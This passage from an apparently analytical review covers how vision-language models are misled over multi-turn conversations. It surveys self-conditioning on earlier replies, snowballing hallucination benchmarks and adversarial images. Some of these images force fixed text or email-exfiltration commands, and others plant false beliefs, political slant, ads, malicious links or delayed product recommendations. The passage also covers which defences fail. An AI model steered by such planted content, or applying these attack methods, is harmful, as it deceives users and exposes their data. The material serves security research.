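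When the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, may make it less likely to simply continue the text in front of it. The software also drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

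This seems to contradict Laban and colleagues, who found that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost about as badly as the others. A difference between the tasks may explain this. A model can recalculate the running sum from the words the user has named, without using its earlier answers. In the snowball conversation, a reasoning model writes longer replies with more assumptions, and may then confuse its own assumptions with what the user said. Reasoning may therefore protect a model only when it leads the model to disregard its earlier replies. Whether it would do so after the model has said it intends to talk like a pirate is an open question.

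The difficulty of each turn also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models of the same sizes correctly maintain a counter that only goes up by one in conditions where they get the running sum wrong.

Imitation also appears in more practical tasks. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents copy their own earlier responses as if these were worked examples to follow. In identical situations, agents copied more when the context was longer. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated agent failures on three benchmarks and estimated that 20 to 48 percent, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective.

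If pirate speech in a model's replies leads to more pirate speech, as arithmetic errors lead to more errors, the steering in dialog poisoning could be self-reinforcing. But the comparison is imperfect, because the rewritten histories contained up to 99 replies, while dialog poisoning starts with one. The wrong sums also had no common wording, so the models were picking up an abstract pattern, a tendency to be wrong. A manner of speaking is more obvious and may be easier to copy, but none of these experiments tested one.

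### The authority of assistant messages

OpenAI does not intend its models to follow instructions in their own replies. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then defaults that context can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers assistant messages, tool outputs, and quoted text and images in other messages, so it includes both adversarial images and poisoned replies. The Spec also directs the model not to let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to these levels in the August 2026 update.

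The rule is harder to apply than it looks when a reply declares what the model intends to do. If a user asks for short answers and the model promises them, the user expects the model to keep the promise. Under the Spec, the promise binds the model only because the user asked for it. To tell a poisoned declaration from an honest one, the model has to check whether the user requested the behavior. Such a request need not be unusual. OpenAI's own example of a user overriding a default is asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

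The Spec describes a goal that OpenAI acknowledges its production models do not fully meet. One way to approach it is instruction-hierarchy training, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It teaches a model to prioritize the higher-ranked source. Measurements of compliance are mixed. *Who is In Charge?*, a 2025 study, found that models obey the ranking of system over user much less than they obey social cues such as an apparent consensus. Its probes showed that the models represent the conflict between system and user instructions internally.

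Ye and colleagues tested whether models follow commands in tool output by hiding ordinary commands in web pages, with 100 attempts per model. Most models complied in 0 to 2 percent of attempts, and gpt-oss-20b complied in 26 percent. Ye and colleagues argue that the low rates come from models recognising familiar attacks, not from tracking who is speaking. Models complied much more often in other versions of the test, which supports this explanation.

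Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, come closest to testing the authority of the assistant's turn. In their conversations, the user and the assistant give conflicting information, for example different values for the same letter. The model must then state the value. Over many conversations, the score is

(N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

where the two counts are the answers that agree with each side. It runs from −1 for a model that always follows the assistant's statements to +1 for one that always follows the user's.

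Among 52 models, most of those trained to follow instructions favoured the user, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scoring close to +0.8, while reasoning models scored near zero. Further experiments showed that training on human preferences strengthens the lean towards the user and training on reasoning weakens it. Role markers clearly mattered in these tests. This is compatible with the results of Ye and colleagues, because the user and the assistant used the same wording here, so style could not affect which one the model favoured.

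A score near zero means that a model followed text in the assistant's turn about as often as text in the user's, not that it ignored its own replies. A model that always followed the latest statement would also score zero, since Pan and colleagues balanced the order. In either case, many recent models don't seem to prioritize the user's statements over their own, though OpenAI's ranking calls for it.

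Pan and colleagues, however, tested facts rather than commands. None of these studies places an instruction in an earlier assistant turn and counts how often the model follows it. The controlled edits by Sinha and Li show that the content of earlier replies can affect later accuracy, and the figures for explicit instructions come from tests that put them in system messages, user messages and tool output. A test of conflicting instructions would not settle the matter either, because a user who asks what season a picture shows has said nothing about style, so the pirate instruction does not conflict with any other instruction. To resist it, the model would have to stop treating its own replies as a source of instructions.

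## Experiments in which a false earlier reply outweighs the image

The running-sum experiments that showed self-conditioning used only text, but in dialog poisoning the model also has an image, which may support a different answer from its earlier reply. Researchers have studied such conflicts using unaltered photographs and ordinary mistakes. They add a false statement about a photograph to the conversation, ask about the disputed detail, and check whether the answer follows the text or the photograph.

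Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a statement that does not match the image. In hallucination snowballing, an early hallucination leads the model to make further false claims that it would not otherwise have made. When the early hallucination is in one of the model's own replies, it influences later replies through the reply route, while the image counteracts that influence.

### The same question with and without a false description

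Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, began with mistakes that models make by themselves. They asked GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 to describe pictures. When a description contained an error, they asked about the wrong detail, both in the same conversation and in a fresh one. The models repeated the error in the original conversation on more than 59 percent of the questions they answered correctly in the fresh one.

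This pilot resembles a real chat, but every model makes different mistakes, so it is hard to compare models on the same questions. For their main experiment, MMHalSnowball, the researchers therefore used mistakes prepared in advance. They took photographs with questions and answers from an existing collection and had ChatGPT invent a wrong answer to each question, then write a fluent description of the picture that included it. In one example, the user asks for a description, the assistant's turn wrongly describes a skateboarder's trousers as striking red, and the user asks what colour the trousers are.

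The benchmark contains 4,973 such conversations. Each model answered every question twice, once after the false description and once with only the image and the question. The results below are from runs that added a formatting prompt to answer with a single word or phrase.

A drop in accuracy shows that the false description did harm, but not that the model believed it. Zhong and colleagues therefore also measured the flip rate. If C is the set of questions that a model answers correctly without any history, then

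flip rate = (questions in C that get the planted wrong answer after the false description) / (all questions in C)

| Model | Accuracy without history | Accuracy after a false description | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.24% | 14.96% | 78.21% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.07% | 14.74% | 78.21% |
| CogVLM | 75.17% | 2.63% | 93.07% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.94% | 20.03% | 71.70% |
| GPT-4V | 60.49% | 52.00% | 23.30% |

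LLaVA-1.5-7B, a successor to the LLaVA model in the 2023 attack, switched to the planted answer on almost four in five of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The larger version did no better. All the open models lost at least 31 percentage points of accuracy.

GPT-4V lost only 8.49 points, and in some replies it pointed out the earlier mistake and corrected it. The small drop slightly overstates its robustness, because GPT-4V refused to answer about 12 percent of the questions when they came without a conversation history, which lowered its starting score. Measured by the flip rate, which excludes those questions, GPT-4V adopted the planted answer almost a quarter of the time.

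The effect also depended on the kind of mistake. When the description mentioned an object that was not in the picture and the user asked whether the object was there, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 81.65 to 1.14 percent. For mistakes about relations such as left and right, it fell from 83.76 to 38.09 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the models' tendency to say yes contributed to the larger drop. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA correctly said no to most of the questions about missing objects when no description came before them.

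### A true description of similar length

The false description also makes the conversation longer, which might reduce accuracy whatever the text contains. To test this, Zhong and colleagues replaced it with a true description of about the same length. LLaVA-1.5-7B then answered 89.28 percent of the questions correctly, 18 points more than with no history. When the earlier exchange was unrelated to the details of the picture, accuracy was 65.35 percent, about 6 points less than with no history. So the content of the false description caused most of the loss of accuracy.

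The true description contains the answer, so it isn't a neutral control. Its large benefit suggests that LLaVA takes the answer from the text when it can, whether the text is right or wrong. A history can therefore help a lot. *MultiVerse* (2025), a benchmark of complex conversations about images, also reports that smaller or weaker models do much better when they receive the full dialogue.

After the irrelevant exchange, LLaVA-1.5-7B switched to the planted wrong answer on 14.93 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, although nothing in the conversation mentioned that answer. Random sampling may account for much of this, since the experiment used a temperature of 1 and a changed answer to a yes-or-no question always matches the planted one. The 14.93 percent is the baseline for judging the 78.21 percent flip rate after a false description.

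The MMHalSnowball experiment did not test whether it mattered that the false description was in the assistant's turn. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried persuasive prompts that contradict the picture. After a single round, the performance of 11 vision-language models fell by more than 48.2 percent on average. Text can evidently override an image even when it isn't the model's own earlier reply. The MMHalSnowball results therefore show that a false earlier reply can strongly affect a model's later answers, but not that a model gives more weight to its own replies than to other text.

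### A false premise over six turns

MMHalSnowball has only one exchange before the question. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, extended the idea to dialogues of six turns, each about one photograph:

- At turns 1 and 2, the user asks what the picture shows and then asks about finer details.
- At turn 3, the user asks a question with a false premise, for example why an animal that isn't in the picture is running. The correct response is to reject the premise.
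- At turn 4, the user refers back to the false detail with a word such as "it", and at turn 5 asks the model to draw a conclusion from it.
- At turn 6, the user asks the model to look closely at the image again.

The benchmark has 4,992 dialogues, and the researchers tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades had a correlation above 0.85 with those of three human experts. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

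| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35% | 1.70% | 0.60% | 0.50% | 33.10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.65% | 51.45% | 13.85% | 5.05% | 72.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.95% | 46.70% | 51.85% | 49.35% | 77.80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05% | 61.25% | 59.45% | 65.15% | 76.35% |

LLaVA almost never rejected the false premise. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected it about half the time at turn 3 but almost never by turn 5. GPT-5 rejected it about half the time throughout, and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was as accurate at turn 5 as at turn 1. A collapse is therefore common but not inevitable when a user keeps building on the falsehood.

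Kimi's average stayed steady, but the model answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly in only 36.95 percent of the dialogues. GPT-5 did so in 23.25 percent. If success at each turn were independent of the others, these figures would be lower, about 24 and 12 percent, so mistakes tend to occur in the same dialogues. This could be because one mistake leads to the next, but it could also be because some pictures are harder than others.

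Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to text gradually suppressing the evidence from the image. When they removed turn 1 or turn 2, the collapse came correspondingly earlier, which ties it to the false premise rather than to a particular number of turns.

### Whose replies were in the history?

In MMHalSnowball, the falsehood appears only in the assistant's turn, and the final question is neutral. In MM-Snowball, the user introduces the false premise and keeps building on it. The model's intervening replies could add to the effect, but this is difficult to judge from the benchmark.

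The dataset contains a correct and a false scripted reply for every turn. The paper and its appendices don't specify whether the tested models received these scripted replies or their own earlier replies as history. The results would mean different things for dialog poisoning in each case.

If the models received their own replies, Qwen3-VL-8B's fall from 51 to 5 percent could be an example of self-reinforcing error. A model that accepted the premise at turn 3 would have read its own false statement at turn 4 and added another. Kimi's good result at turn 5 would be partly due to its earlier correct replies. If the history instead contained scripted false replies, all the models read the same text, and Kimi resisted several false statements in the assistant's turns. The decline in the other models would then show the effect of planted text, but not that their own mistakes led to more.

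In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) added each model's own replies to the history as the conversation went on. In each ten-turn dialogue, the user asks three accurate questions, then misdescribes the same thing in the image from turn 4 to turn 10, for instance by calling a train a bus. Across 20 models and 1,080 images, the models explicitly corrected 56 percent of errors about what an object was, 41 percent of errors about attributes such as colour, and 15 percent of errors about location.

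Some models kept correcting the user at a fairly steady rate, while others did so noticeably less after the first false question. So models don't all give in more and more when their own replies are in the history. But Ma and colleagues measured only whether a model objects, and a model may notice a mistake without objecting. When the user asked about the "bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 replied that it appeared to be at a station platform. It may have recognised the train and answered anyway, and the researchers do not count such an answer as an error.

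Jiang and colleagues do not report a test of MM-Snowball's later questions without the history, which would help to separate the effect of the questions from that of the earlier text. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) includes such a test for a different set of conversations. Without the history, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture stayed between 21 and 25 percent after the opening turns, so later questions do not necessarily cause more hallucinations. However, those questions were not designed to mislead in the way that turns 3 to 5 of MM-Snowball are.

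### Two methods that give the image more weight

If the text in the history overrides the image, one remedy is to make the model rely more on the image. Zhong and colleagues proposed a method called residual visual decoding, which needs no further training. For each token of the reply, the model computes its scores twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the image and the current question. The method then blends the two:

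scores = (1 − α) × scores(image, history, question) + α × scores(image, question)

A high α gives the history less influence. The method sets α by comparing the model's predictions from the image and question with its predictions from the question alone. The difference between them, τ, ranges from 0 to 1 and is large when the image strongly affects the answer. The formula is α = min(βτ, 1), where β controls how much the method relies on the image for a given τ.

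With β set to 2, residual visual decoding raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy after a false description from 14.96 to 32.84 percent and lowered the flip rate from 78.21 to 53.52 percent. To check that the model could still use its earlier replies, the researchers hid a six-digit number in one and asked for it later. LLaVA picked the right number 91.54 percent of the time, compared with 92.84 percent without the method. A more aggressive setting, which measured the difference between the predictions in another way, raised accuracy after a false description to 59.36 percent but cut accuracy on the number test to 49.85 percent. The method does not distinguish false replies from useful ones, so stronger protection against false replies also reduces the model's ability to use the useful ones.

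Jiang and colleagues built on this with conflict-aware visual rectification, which keeps the blending of scores and adds a correction inside the network. The method measures the model's uncertainty about each next token. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the method mixes visual tokens back into the model's internal state, giving the most weight to those most similar to that state.

On MM-Snowball, neither method achieved much:

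| Model and method | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no correction | 1.70% | 0.50% | 33.10% |
| With residual visual decoding | 1.45% | 0.50% | 32.95% |
| With conflict-aware visual rectification | 2.00% | 0.65% | 35.25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no correction | 32.75% | 3.15% | 46.90% |
| With residual visual decoding | 32.80% | 3.30% | 47.20% |
| With conflict-aware visual rectification | 33.05% | 3.50% | 47.85% |

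At turn 5, Jiang and colleagues' method produced three more correct answers from LLaVA in 2,000 dialogues, and seven more from Qwen2.5-VL. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so they don't support the paper's claim that the method significantly flattens the decline.

Residual visual decoding gained LLaVA 18 points on MMHalSnowball and nothing on MM-Snowball, probably because the false text appears in different places. In MMHalSnowball, the question is neutral, so the model can avoid the falsehood by ignoring the history. In MM-Snowball, the question at turn 5 repeats the falsehood, so ignoring the history doesn't remove it. At turn 4, the "it" in the question may be unclear without the history. If this explanation is right, much of the collapse on MM-Snowball comes from the user's misleading questions, and the benchmark is weaker evidence than MMHalSnowball that the model's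 own replies mislead it.

### Looking again at the image

When the user asks the model to look again at turn 6, accuracy rises sharply in almost all the models, from 5.05 to 72.05 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model kept the visual information through the earlier turns and that the text had only suppressed it.

The recovery shows that a model can still use an image from turn 1 at turn 6, but it is less clear how much of the recovery comes from using the image again. Qwen3-VL-8B, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 all scored about 10 points higher at turn 6 than they had at turn 1, before anyone misled them. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from easier questions, or from questions that are no longer worded as if the falsehood were true.

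In an earlier test, Zhong and colleagues added a request to answer based on the given image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy after a false description fell from 14.96 to 13.41 percent. They suspected the model was bad at following complex instructions. *MedBench v5* (2026), which tests models on clinical cases, reports that explicit contradiction sometimes makes a model more cautious but does not reliably stop an unsupported claim from spreading to later turns.

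These experiments are also limited as evidence about dialog poisoning because they all plant false facts, not instructions. A model can answer a question about the trousers by copying the false description, but to follow an instruction to talk like a pirate, it has to change how it writes. On the other hand, the photograph shows the real colour of the trousers, while nothing in an ordinary picture contradicts an instruction about style. A poisoned reply could therefore be more or less effective than a false description, and the 78 percent flip rate can't be used to estimate how often it would work.

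The photographs in these experiments were also unaltered. Looking at the image again helps because it contains the correct answer and the error is in the text. In dialog poisoning, the error begins in the image, so looking again would probably help less and could even renew the attack. This is an inference that the experiments did not test.

Telling the model to look closely and say what it sees might also lead it to write the instruction again, adding another copy to the conversation history. This request is similar to the one in the 2023 experiments, where the attacker optimised the image for a user who asks for a description. But the model might not repeat the instruction, because the attacker optimised the image for the first turn, when there was no earlier conversation.

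A vision-language model can't always correct a mistake by looking at the image again. Some programs that speed up these models discard most of the visual tokens at turn 1 and keep the rest in the KV cache for later turns. *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026) describes a case in which LLaVA-1.5-7B, running with such a program, confused the texts of two street signs and made the same mistake at the next turn, because it was still using the same faulty visual tokens. An adversarial image would present a similar problem, but with an error that someone chose deliberately.

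The two correction methods could have the same weakness. Residual visual decoding computes one set of scores without the history, which would remove the poisoned reply from that calculation but leave the adversarial image in it. This should help if the image affects only the first reply. But the method could make later answers worse if the image can steer those too, because it relies more on the image when the image changes the model's predictions more. The attacker optimised the perturbation to change those predictions.

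## Images that keep steering a conversation without an instruction in the reply

An adversarial image can steer a model's answers without first making the model write an instruction. The attacker optimises the image directly on the answers, so the user sees a slanted or false answer but no instruction. These attacks are designed to work through the image rather than through an earlier reply. If the image alone can account for some of the steering, the pirate speech of 2023 is weaker evidence for the effect of the poisoned reply.

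### From a fixed sentence to a behaviour

The 2023 dialog-poisoning images made a model produce one target text. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, extended the idea to a whole pattern of behaviour, using a method they call behaviour matching. The attacker chooses a rule B that assigns a desired answer B(c) to every user input c, and then searches for the image that solves

minimise over image: Σ L( θ(c, image), B(c) )

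The sum runs over a large collection of inputs, θ is the model, and L is the same cross-entropy loss as in the 2023 experiment. The rule can be constant, so that the model gives the same sentence whatever the user types, or it can depend on the input. In one attack, the model had to copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker.

Bailey and colleagues optimised their images on 52,000 general instructions and tested them on 1,000 others, using the 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA. When each colour value could change by at most 8/255 of its range, the model wrote the fixed sentence exactly in 99 percent of the tests and produced a working email command in 73 percent. At a limit of 2/255, both attacks failed every time.

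Dialog poisoning begins by getting a chosen text into the model's reply. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this step only with users who asked for a description. The fixed-sentence attack fills that gap, since the 99 percent figure shows that one image can force a sentence in response to almost any input. But in the fixed-sentence tests, the model output only that sentence and did not answer the user's question.

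Some behaviours are hard to define through example answers. If an attacker wants the model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome, the answers to most questions, such as what the capital of the United States is, would be the same with or without that belief. Example answers would therefore contain almost no information about it. Bailey and colleagues developed prompt matching to address this. They gave the model a written statement of the false claim and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next token. They then adjusted an image until the model produced similar probabilities with the image in place of the statement. These probabilities can shift slightly even when the wording of the answer stays the same, so they provide more information for the optimisation.

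Prompt matching also avoids the modality gap, which had defeated the 2023 attempt to turn an image into the vectors of a written instruction. The image only has to produce output similar to the text's, so its vectors can differ. With no limit on how much the pixels could change, the model answered 85 percent of 20 test questions as if the tower were in Rome, compared with 100 percent for the written claim. It named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower, so it was doing more than repeating a sentence. When each pixel value could change by at most 32/255, the rate fell to 40 percent, and at 8/255 it fell to 5 percent, or one question in 20. A perturbation small enough to escape notice could make the model output a chosen sentence, but could hardly make it answer other questions as if a false claim were true.

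Each of these tests consisted of a single input, so they don't show what such an image would do at turn 5.

### An image as a soft prompt

Zhang and colleagues wanted images that leave the model able to answer questions about the picture but slant every answer. They describe their images as soft prompts. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that steers a language model when added to its input, and it need not correspond to any words. Developers find soft prompts by optimisation, which takes less computation than retraining a model. An outsider can't normally insert vectors into another person's chat, but an image can carry in something like a soft prompt, because its pixels determine the visual tokens, which are also vectors.

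For each of 15 photographs, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions a user might ask and answer them with the desired slant. They used 40 percent of the question-answer pairs to optimise the image and the rest to test it. The answers have only the slant in common, so an image that forced one fixed sentence would match very few of them. The optimisation therefore favours an image that adds the slant and leaves the content to the model.

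This is behaviour matching with questions about one picture as the inputs. It differs from prompt matching in the source of the desired answers. Prompt matching imitates the model's own response to a written instruction, so it can't be expected to get more from the model than the instruction does. Zhang and colleagues took their answers from ChatGPT, a more capable system, so their images could in principle draw out behaviour that the target model doesn't show when a user asks for it.

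They tested twelve properties, which they call meta-objectives: positive, negative and neutral sentiment; formal and informal style; answers in English, French and Spanish; Republican and Democratic bias; an advertisement for a cryptocurrency scheme; and a link to a malicious website. The table leaves out neutral, formal and English answers because the models mostly gave those anyway. Each cell shows the percentage of answers with the property when the model received no instruction, a written instruction, and the altered image without an instruction.

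| Property | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 8 / 31 | 0 / 5 / 36 |
| Informal | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Republican bias | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Democratic bias | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
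| Advertisement | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Malicious link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The image did better than the written instruction in 20 of these 27 comparisons. But the written instructions often worked poorly. The image produced the desired property in more than half the answers in only three cases, all with MiniGPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that training these models to describe pictures suppressed some abilities of their underlying language models, and that the images restore those abilities. That would explain why LLaVA can answer in Spanish when an image steers it to, but not when a user tells it to. The comparison also favours the image, because the researchers optimised its pixels for the task but not the wording of the instruction.

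ChatGPT judged about 96 percent of the answers relevant to both the question and the picture. Answers to images made with an earlier jailbreaking method scored zero on the same test, even though both methods had the same limit on pixel changes. Sensible answers therefore depend on what the attacker optimised the image to produce, not just on keeping the perturbation small.

These success rates are for single answers. The paper's formulas contain one question and one image, with no conversation history, so the rates are evidence that an image can change the style of an answer without earlier replies contributing.

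The paper also states that the model's entire conversation about the picture will follow the hidden instruction, and supports this with printed examples. In one, LLaVA correctly answers that an apple is red. When asked what the colour represents, it says the redistribution of wealth, and it defends this when the user asks why. By the third answer, the model could be drawing on the image, its own second answer, or both. The steering could even be self-reinforcing, but the paper doesn't measure this.

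### Other models and processed images

Bailey and colleagues' fixed-sentence images had a success rate of zero on a model that wasn't used to optimise them. An image optimised on two models at once worked on both, with success rates of 99.8 and 80.6 percent, but failed every time on a third.

Zhang and colleagues had more success. They optimised images on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tested them on four other open models. On average, images meant to produce positive answers raised the share of such answers from 16 to 39 percent, and those meant to produce negative answers raised their share from about 12 to 33 percent. These are best cases, because the researchers tried ten versions of each image and reported the most successful. On GPT-4o, the share of positive answers fell from 28 to 23 percent when the image was meant to raise it, and the share of negative answers barely changed.

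The papers' different goals probably explain part of the contrast between them. An attempt to force a fixed sentence fails if one character is wrong, while a slight shift in tone is enough to turn some neutral answers positive. Dialog poisoning falls between the two, because the poisoned reply doesn't need exact wording but must contain an instruction that the model can recognise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the images still worked on MiniGPT-4 after three defences, each of which changes the picture before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, Gaussian noise adds small random changes to the pixels, and DiffPure uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version. They also tried a different kind of adversarial image, using a technique from Bailey and colleagues that confines all the changes to a visible patch and varies its position during optimisation.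 The table shows how often each image produced the intended sentiment. For unaltered pictures, 18 percent of the answers were positive and 16 percent were negative.

| Defence | Usual perturbation, positive | Usual perturbation, negative | Patch, positive | Patch, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 33% | 54% | 33% |
| JPEG compression | 23% | 10% | 52% | 26% |
| Gaussian noise | 66% | 32% | 55% | 32% |
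| DiffPure | 23% | 11% | 25% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three defences block the usual perturbation. Their figures support this for JPEG compression and DiffPure but not for Gaussian noise. With noise, the positive images worked better than with no defence, and the negative ones worked about as well. The patch largely survived compression and noise, but not DiffPure. Bailey and colleagues likewise found that their moving patches withstood strong compression and noise on LLaVA. But a user can see a patch, so the attacker gives up stealth for robustness.

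Another defence tries to detect the perturbation rather than destroy it. Mirroring or slightly blurring an ordinary photograph should leave the vision encoder's vectors similar, but doing the same to an adversarial image may disrupt its finely tuned perturbation and change the vectors more. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.860 for ordinary pictures and 0.605 for adversarial ones in MiniGPT-4, and 0.496 and 0.310 in InstructBLIP. In LLaVA the averages were 0.452 and 0.396, and the scores overlapped so much that the test may not work there.

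Most of these experiments used fairly large perturbations, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 32/255, or about 13 percent of its range. When the researchers halved the limit, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44 to 26 percent, not far above the 18 percent for unaltered pictures.

### A normal first answer and a planted one much later

Schlarmann and Hein attempt a harder attack, visual memory injection, with pixel changes limited to 8/255. The model must reply normally until the user raises a particular topic, perhaps 20 questions after uploading the picture, and then give the attacker's answer.

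The objective has two parts:

maximise over δ: log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y\* | hₖ ‖ xₖ)

x₁ is the user's first question together with the altered image, and y₁ is a normal answer to it. The trigger question xₖ comes at turn k, after the conversation history hₖ, and y\* is the answer the attacker wants. The image is part of x₁, so it is also part of hₖ. The first term rewards an image that the model still describes correctly. Without it, the optimisation could produce an image that makes the model give the attacker's answer to every question, which would alert the user.

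The attacker can't know how long the user will chat before raising the topic, so Schlarmann and Hein varied the length of the conversation history while optimising the image. They placed the trigger question at turn 2, then at turn 3, and so on up to turn 8, then repeated the cycle. An image that works at only one of these turns scores poorly at the others.

In two of the four scenarios, the user asks where a photograph of a landmark was taken and later asks which stock to buy or which party to vote for. The attacker wants the model to answer GameStop or the National Freedom Party. In the other two, the user asks for a caption to an everyday photograph and later wants to buy a car or a phone. Here the attacker wants it to recommend an "Apple iCar", which doesn't exist, or a particular Motorola phone. The scenarios use 20 landmark photographs and 20 everyday ones.

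The researchers attacked Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, three open models with about 8 billion weights each. In the tests, the model generated every reply afresh with the altered image in its input. The longest conversations had 27 turns, with 25 unrelated questions between the first question and the trigger. One set of questions jumped between topics such as email and the rules of snooker, while another followed a user planning a holiday. The researchers had not used either set in the optimisation.

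### Success only if the earlier replies stay clean

A model that recommends GameStop in every reply would also recommend it at turn 27, but it would hardly fool anyone. Schlarmann and Hein therefore count a conversation as a success only if it meets two conditions:

success = (target answer at the trigger question) × (no target keyword in any earlier reply)

Each factor is 1 or 0. The target answer must contain the right keyword and no refusal or competitor's name, so a reply that recommends both GameStop and Microsoft counts as a failure. The combined success rate is the average over the attacked images.

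Four people checked a sample of 28 target answers and 28 earlier replies. They agreed with the keyword test in every case and found 95.2 percent of the earlier replies helpful. The sample came only from conversations that had counted as successes, so the check can't show how many real effects the keyword test misses. In one likely example from the paper, Qwen3-VL was asked for a car recommendation and suggested an Apple iMac, then pointed out that this is a desktop computer. The image evidently affected the answer, but it doesn't contain the required keyword.

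Schlarmann and Hein's attack sometimes succeeded against each of the three models in all four scenarios, including in conversations with more than 10,000 tokens between the image and the trigger question. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL. Rewording the first question and the trigger question reduced the success rate slightly. Each plotted rate is an average over only 20 images, so small differences mean little.

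The planted answers were often more persuasive than the attacker had specified. The attacker had optimised the image only to produce a one-sentence recommendation of the non-existent car, but Qwen2.5-VL added a long list of invented features, from emergency braking to an engine made by Apple.

Images made for Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other developers had built from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. A company that builds a private model on a public one may therefore inherit the weakness. Schlarmann and Hein had no method for attacking models available only through a company's servers.

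Even a moderate success rate can be enough for this attack, because the attacker has a copy of the model and can test each picture, then publish only those that work. An attacker using dialog poisoning could select images in the same way.

### Taking the method apart

To find out which parts of the method matter, Schlarmann and Hein compared four versions on Qwen3-VL in the stock scenario:

- The single-target version optimises the image for one question and one answer. It failed almost completely beyond the first turn.
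- Adding the normal first answer helped in very short conversations.
- Adding a history of fixed length helped considerably at all lengths.
- Varying the length of the history gave the best results, especially in long conversations.

When the researchers scored the two conditions separately, the single-target image sometimes still produced the recommendation in later turns. It also put GameStop into unrelated replies more often than the other versions, and the researchers counted those conversations as failures. In all four versions, any unrelated mentions appeared early in the conversation.

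Quadrupling the number of optimisation steps made the images less successful in the holiday conversations, probably because they had become too closely adapted to the histories used to optimise them.

In the single-target attack, the forced text was a recommendation to buy a stock and contained no instruction about how to answer later questions. Dialog poisoning relies on such an instruction, so the single-target result is not a failed test of it, even though both attacks optimise an image for one reply and then check later replies.

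The success measure would also have ruled out most forms of dialog poisoning. If an image made the model say in its first reply that it would recommend GameStop whenever the user asked about stocks, that reply would contain a forbidden keyword. The conversation would then count as a failure even if the model later recommended GameStop when asked about stocks.

In the single-target attack, an image optimised only for the first reply had little lasting effect on the answers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also optimised their images only for the first reply in their 2023 experiment, so this result makes it somewhat more likely that the instruction in the reply, more than the image itself, steered the later answers there. The comparison is loose, though, because the 2023 images had no pixel limit, the models were different, and a general change of style may last longer than one specific recommendation.

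### Does the image do all the work?

In a successful visual memory injection, the model recommends GameStop although the user's questions never mention it. The keyword test excludes conversations in which an earlier reply names the company. The model also normally declines to suggest a stock, so the choice of company must come from the altered pixels.

The way the researchers optimised the images also suggests that the images can steer a conversation without an instruction in the reply. The researchers filled the history with replies that the model had given to the unaltered picture, so the perturbation had to raise the probability of the planted answer without help from the wording of those replies.

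In the tests, however, the altered image influenced the model's replies, and the keyword test can't detect every trace of that influence. Some of the printed conversations contain odd replies that passed the test. In one, the user uploads a picture of a building in Seville and asks how to organise an email inbox. Qwen2.5-VL first replies that the picture is of no use for this. In the version about holidays, it recommends Seville and mentions the building again. In the phone scenario, Qwen3-VL answers the email question by describing its own habits, as if it were a person with an inbox.

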